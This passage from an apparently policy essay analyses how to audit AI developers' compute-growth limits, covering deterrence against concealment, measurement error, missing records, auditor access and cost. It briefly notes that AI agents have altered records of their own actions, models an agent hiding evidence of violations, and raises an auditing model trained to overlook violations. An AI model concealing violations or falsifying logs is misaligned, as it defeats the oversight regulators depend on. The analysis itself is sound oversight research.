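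- evidence of the violation survives the attempt to conceal it;
- the agent cannot learn whether it will face an audit before it acts;
- the penalty can be made as large as necessary, instead of stopping at the loss of the reward.

For each way of concealing a violation, the audit probability has to be at least

(gain − cost of concealment) ÷ (chance that an audit still finds the evidence × penalty).

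Suppose cheating is worth $100 million and the penalty is $2 billion. If the cheater hides nothing and an audit would find the evidence 90% of the time, the audit probability must be at least 100 ÷ (0.9 × 2,000) = 5.6% to deter cheating. If the cheater spends $20 million on concealment, which cuts the chance of finding the evidence to 40%, the net gain falls to $80 million but the minimum audit probability rises to 80 ÷ (0.4 × 2,000) = 10%. If the same $20 million would erase the evidence completely, an audit would have no chance of finding it, so no audit rate or penalty would be enough to deter cheating.

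In that last case, a regulator has to deter violations by getting better evidence, making concealment harder or more expensive, or reducing the gain. It could reduce the gain by subtracting any overrun from later allowances. It could also be more lenient with developers that report their own errors, although Gans and Holden show that a fine low enough to encourage confession may be too low to prevent the violation.

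Two of their other results matter for a compute audit. More auditing deters some violators but leads the rest to hide better, so the share of remaining violators that auditors catch can fall. And if a cheat can pay to learn about the draw in advance, the audit rate has a minimum that higher penalties cannot lower. Advance warning is worth the most when audits are rare and penalties are severe, so that combination is the most vulnerable.

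Gans and Holden believe the mechanisms also apply to people, but firms differ from AI agents in ways that make them harder to deter in some respects and easier in others. An agent's developer can set the penalty at any level in training, whereas a company can lose only what it owns, though its executives can go to prison. Concealment may cost an agent nothing if it uses its developer's resources. A company has to pay for it and usually needs accomplices, any of whom might talk. That makes a firm easier to deter than the agent in the model, provided that penalties are large and other people hold some of the evidence.

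Companies also learn from how often they are audited. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that decides each period whether to comply, without knowing whether its inspector is short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes a shortage look more likely. Suppose a company thinks its inspector is equally likely to have a 30% or a 10% chance of auditing it each year. After five years without an audit, it should think there is a 78% chance that the lower rate is the true one. A regulator that relies on rare audits should therefore publish how many it carries out across the industry, so that a company that has not been audited for years does not conclude that audits have stopped.

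Whether evidence survives depends largely on who controls the logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that an operator with access to the machine that stores a log can rewrite the log without detection, unless the records are tamper-evident. AI agents have altered records of their own actions, so no person or system that writes a log should also control it. A separate service could send the regulator hashes of new entries every few minutes, leaving very little time to change an entry before its hash was outside the developer's reach.

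## Deciding whether the limit was kept

Even with complete and honest records, an auditor can only estimate a developer's growth. If the estimate is 1.5 and the limit is 1.58, the finding depends on how wrong the estimate could be and on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

### What a 6% error does to each kind of limit

Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error in their proposed compute disclosures to about 6%, even under the pressure of a real slowdown. They worry most that a company might use compute outside the company or classify capabilities work as something else. It could do either without explicitly lying, so they would have each company state in its report that it is doing neither. The 6% is their judgment about a system that has only been proposed, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

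Suppose that 6% is one standard deviation, so that about two thirds of measurements fall within 6% of the true figure. This is an assumption for the example, since Dean and Larsen describe 6% as a limit on the error. If the errors in the two years are unrelated, then

error in growth = √(6%² + 6%²) ≈ 8.5%.

To be 95% sure that growth was under the limit, the auditor needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or 14%. The highest measured growth that passes is therefore

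1.58 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1.39.

The developer can increase its compute by only 39%, a third less than the 58% the rule allows. Checking a fixed threshold takes only one measurement, so the margin is about 10%. A developer can be sure of staying within a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if its model's measured compute is at most 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP.

If 6% is instead the largest misstatement a dishonest developer could make without being caught, the worst case is that last year's figure is 6% too high and this year's is 6% too low. True growth would then be 1.06 ÷ 0.94 = 1.13 times measured growth, and the highest measured growth that could pass would be 1.40, almost the same as before.

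A limit on capabilities compute alone would need a wider margin. If a developer reports that 20 of its 100 units of compute went to capabilities work but has misclassified another 6, it used 26 units for that work, which is 30% more than it reported.

### Errors that cancel

The 14% margin assumes that the two years' errors have nothing to do with each other. In practice, the same staff would probably use much the same method both times and make some of the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error in growth is 6% × √(2 × (1 − ρ)):

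| Correlation between the two years' errors | Error in growth | Highest measured growth that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 4.2% | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.58 |

A constant bias does not cancel when a measurement is compared with a fixed threshold. If a developer's method always underestimates compute by 6%, a model that took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP will measure 0.99 × 10^26 and pass a threshold of 10^26, however many times the auditor repeats the test. A growth limit is therefore harder to audit than a threshold when the method changes, but can be easier when the method stays the same.

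The bias is most likely to change when the limit starts, because developers have little reason to misclassify work before then. Suppose a developer correctly reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the base year, then uses 6.6 × 10^25 the next year but leaves out 6% of it. Its compute appears to have grown by a factor of 1.55, when it actually grew by a factor of 1.65. If the developer keeps leaving out 6% every year, its later growth rates will be correct because the hidden share is constant, but it will keep the extra compute from the first year it underreported.

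METR, an outside organisation, has measured growth at Anthropic, though in the capability of its models rather than in compute. It estimated that scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered at least as much as random error. METR also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, so an audit of compute alone would not have revealed the acceleration.

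### How often to test growth

Frequent tests sound stricter, but they leave less growth to measure. A limit of 1.58 a year is equivalent to 1.58^(1/4) ≈ 1.12 a quarter. If each quarter's figure also has a 6% error, the 14% margin is larger than the 12% of permitted growth, and a developer could be sure of passing only by reporting less compute than in the quarter before. Over longer gaps, the margin stays the same while the permitted growth increases:

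| Periods compared | Limit | Highest measured growth that passes | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive quarters | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Consecutive years | 1.58 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Years two apart | 2.50 | 2.19 | 1.48 |
| Years five apart | 9.85 | 8.64 | 1.54 |

Five years is far too long to wait for a finding. An auditor could instead collect records every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, test growth every year, and repeat the test over longer periods as the years pass.

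Frequent records might also reduce the error in the yearly total. If 26 equal fortnightly figures each have an error of 6%, and the errors are unrelated to one another, they partly average out, leaving an error of about 1.2% in the year's total. The highest growth that could pass would then be 1.54. Deliberate errors would not average out, because a developer that wanted to understate its compute would lower every figure.

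### Kept, broken or not shown

With unrelated 6% errors, an auditor can be 95% sure that a developer kept the limit if measured growth is below 1.39, and 95% sure that it broke the limit if measured growth is above 1.80 (1.58 × 1.14). Between those values, the auditor can't be 95% sure either way. The limit is therefore in effect 1.39 if the developer has to prove that it complied, and 1.80 if the regulator has to prove a violation.

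The second rule would be very lenient if the regulator looked at each year separately. A developer that grew by a factor of 1.79 every year would never clearly break a yearly limit, but after two years it would have grown by a factor of 3.2, above the 2.85 at which a two-year comparison shows a violation. A regulator could therefore give developers the benefit of the doubt over one year but not over longer periods.

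Results close to the line have already caused a dispute. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested calling the result roughly two. An error of 2% would have been enough to move that result across the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

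An auditor can also find that a developer has not made its case, much as a financial auditor can give a qualified opinion. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. That finding did not mean the conclusion was wrong. A growth limit would need a rule for what follows such a finding. For example, the developer could have a fixed period to produce better evidence, with no increase in compute in the meantime.

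### When the history is missing or disputed

The AI Futures Project's pacing proposals have no rules for missing records, mergers or new entrants. A regulator would have at least four options, each of which leaves the doubt with someone different:

| Option | Who bears the doubt | New entrants | Merged firms | Firms that buy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only what the surviving records prove | The developer | Start at or near zero | Get little allowance from a company with poor records | Must assume the highest plausible compute for the bought model |
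| Estimate past compute from chips and power | Depends on which end of the range the regulator uses | Gain little, having had few chips | Gain if the estimate for the acquired company is high | Gain little, since the seller's chips also did other work |
| Require a year of reporting before enforcement | The public | Get a small but verified opening figure | Get one combined figure without old records | Still lack records of models trained earlier |
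| Use a scheduled ceiling until records exist | Depends on where the regulator sets the ceiling | Get the same maximum as everyone else | Lose one of two ceilings if each developer has one | Still need the bought model's compute |

Suppose a developer has verified records of 6 × 10^25 FLOP for this year but can prove only 3 × 10^25 for last year. Evidence from chips and power suggests that last year's actual total was between 3.5 and 4.5 × 10^25. Under the first option, the developer's growth factor is 2.0 and it fails, even if it really used 4 × 10^25 last year and grew by a factor of only 1.5. This is harsh on a developer that lost its records by accident, but any softer rule would give developers a reason to lose them deliberately.

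The estimate puts growth between 1.33 and 1.71, which does not settle whether the developer kept to the limit of 1.58. It is more useful for rejecting extreme claims, such as an opening figure larger than the chips could have produced.

Requiring a year of reporting before enforcing the limit avoids the argument about past compute use. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could set up verification without yet enforcing anything, although the project would prefer to try out the actual limits. The drawback is that the reporting year becomes the new base year. If the developer reports 6 × 10^25, its limit for the next year is 9.5 × 10^25. If it rushes to use 8 × 10^25 instead, its limit rises to 12.6 × 10^25. Even without rushing, a company whose compute is growing fourfold a year would start from a base four times as high as the previous year's.

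A scheduled ceiling needs no opening figure, but a single ceiling high enough for the largest developer to continue barely restrains the others. It may be best to combine the options. Companies would report for a year under a scheduled ceiling, which limits any rush, and then the growth limit would apply. Only provable compute would count towards later opening figures.

**New entrants.** A growth limit needs a minimum allowance F for companies with little or no history:

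C(t) ≤ the larger of g × C(t−1) and F.

If F is 10^25 FLOP and g is 1.58, a new company needs about five years after using its first 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26. A rival that started at 10^26 could by then have reached almost 10^27. The minimum F therefore strongly affects who can compete. It should apply once to each group of companies under common control, or a developer could set up ten subsidiaries and gain another 10^26 FLOP.

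When two companies merge, adding their opening figures, as in a base-year recalculation, keeps the growth rate meaningful. It also gives past compute a market value. Buying a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP last year adds 3.2 × 10^25 to the buyer's allowance, even if the acquired company was failing and would have used none of it. A regulator could refuse to transfer the allowance unless the buyer continues the acquired business. If only provable compute counts, buyers would have reason to inspect a company's ledger before agreeing on a price.

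Suppose a developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP last year and 3 × 10^25 this year, and also bought a model that took between 2 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the bought model counts towards this year's total, that total is between 1.25 and 2.0 times last year's. Neither waiting a year nor setting a scheduled ceiling on each model's full compute would narrow that range. The buyer needs the seller's records, so it should have to obtain them before the sale.

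### Who would do the audit

The AI Futures Project's possible auditors include a government agency, representatives of other companies, and independent firms that the government might certify, as it approves college accreditors. Other companies' representatives would understand the records best but would also learn the most from them. Giving an agency the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. Private firms could start sooner, but for a growth limit an agency should at least hold the opening figures and commitments, so that these remain available after any one auditor's contract ends.

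Developers who choose and pay private auditors may prefer lenient ones. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that a credible market needs rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Auditors have a business interest in such rules, but the false coal reports in China are a good reason to take the argument seriously. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the state's SB 813 would certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the campaign group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms.

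Using several auditors would help with matters of judgment, such as what a job was for. In its separate proposal to limit risk, the AI Futures Project would average several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. But auditors who all rely on the same false ledger will make the same mistake.

### How much access the auditor needs

The AI Futures Project describes levels of access that start with public information and rise to answers to set questions, then employee-level access, and finally auditors who work inside the company or measure its compute directly. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both supported giving outside evaluators employee-like access.

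Employee-level access would let an auditor check what most recorded jobs were for. It might not reveal compute that the company kept off its systems, so the auditor would also need the right to get records directly from cloud providers and chip suppliers. Checking an old opening figure also requires access to archives from before the auditor arrived, including ledgers, contracts and checkpoints.

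At Anthropic, METR's staff saw data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models' performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This access may be enough to assess a trend, but an auditor would need more to rule out a hidden 6%.

### Trade secrets

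Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions can be less extensive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

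A growth auditor could publish less than either of these and still inform the public. The public mainly needs the growth rate, its margin of error, any change of method and the auditor's finding, none of which requires the company to reveal how it trains its models. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification. Rival governments would want more evidence, because they may not trust the auditor.

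The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, in which two sides inspect a program, run it on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. Such a program could read two years of ledgers and report only whether growth was under 1.58. It would not detect false entries, and the board doubts that current chips could keep the data secret from every state. The board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

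AI could also help with the audit. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after it reads confidential files. But if the auditor uses the developer's own model, someone has to make sure that the developer hasn't trained it to overlook violations.

### What an audit might cost

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Stan reports that a separate METR investigation into a hack of Hugging Face used $400,000 of tokens that OpenAI paid for. A full compute audit would also involve site visits, suppliers' records and re-runs. The 300 checks described earlier would take 336,000 H100-hours, or about $670,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

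These audit costs are small for a large developer. If a company could spend $40 billion a year on compute under a limit of 1.58, which is about Anthropic's recent rate, having to stay at 1.39 would prevent it from spending about $5 billion of that. Halving the measurement error from 6% to 3% would restore more than $2 billion. A developer would therefore have good reason to pay for better records if uncertainty counted against it. Small companies would find the same audit much harder to afford, which is another argument for a minimum allowance with simpler reporting.

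The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinions on special hardware for checks between rival states ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility".

Several of the figures needed to set the rules do not appear to exist yet:

- the measured error in any company's full compute ledger;
- the correlation between one year's error and the next, which could move the highest passing growth anywhere from 1.39 to 1.58;
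- the rate at which audits would fail honest developers or pass dishonest ones;
- the full cost of auditing a frontier developer's compute for a year.

Results from single instruments cannot fill these gaps. Kimpson's current sensor, for example, identifies the type of work but not the number of operations, so nobody can convert its detection rate into an error in FLOP. A regulator could get the first two figures by having two teams separately audit the same developer two years in a row and comparing their totals, though this would miss any error both teams shared.
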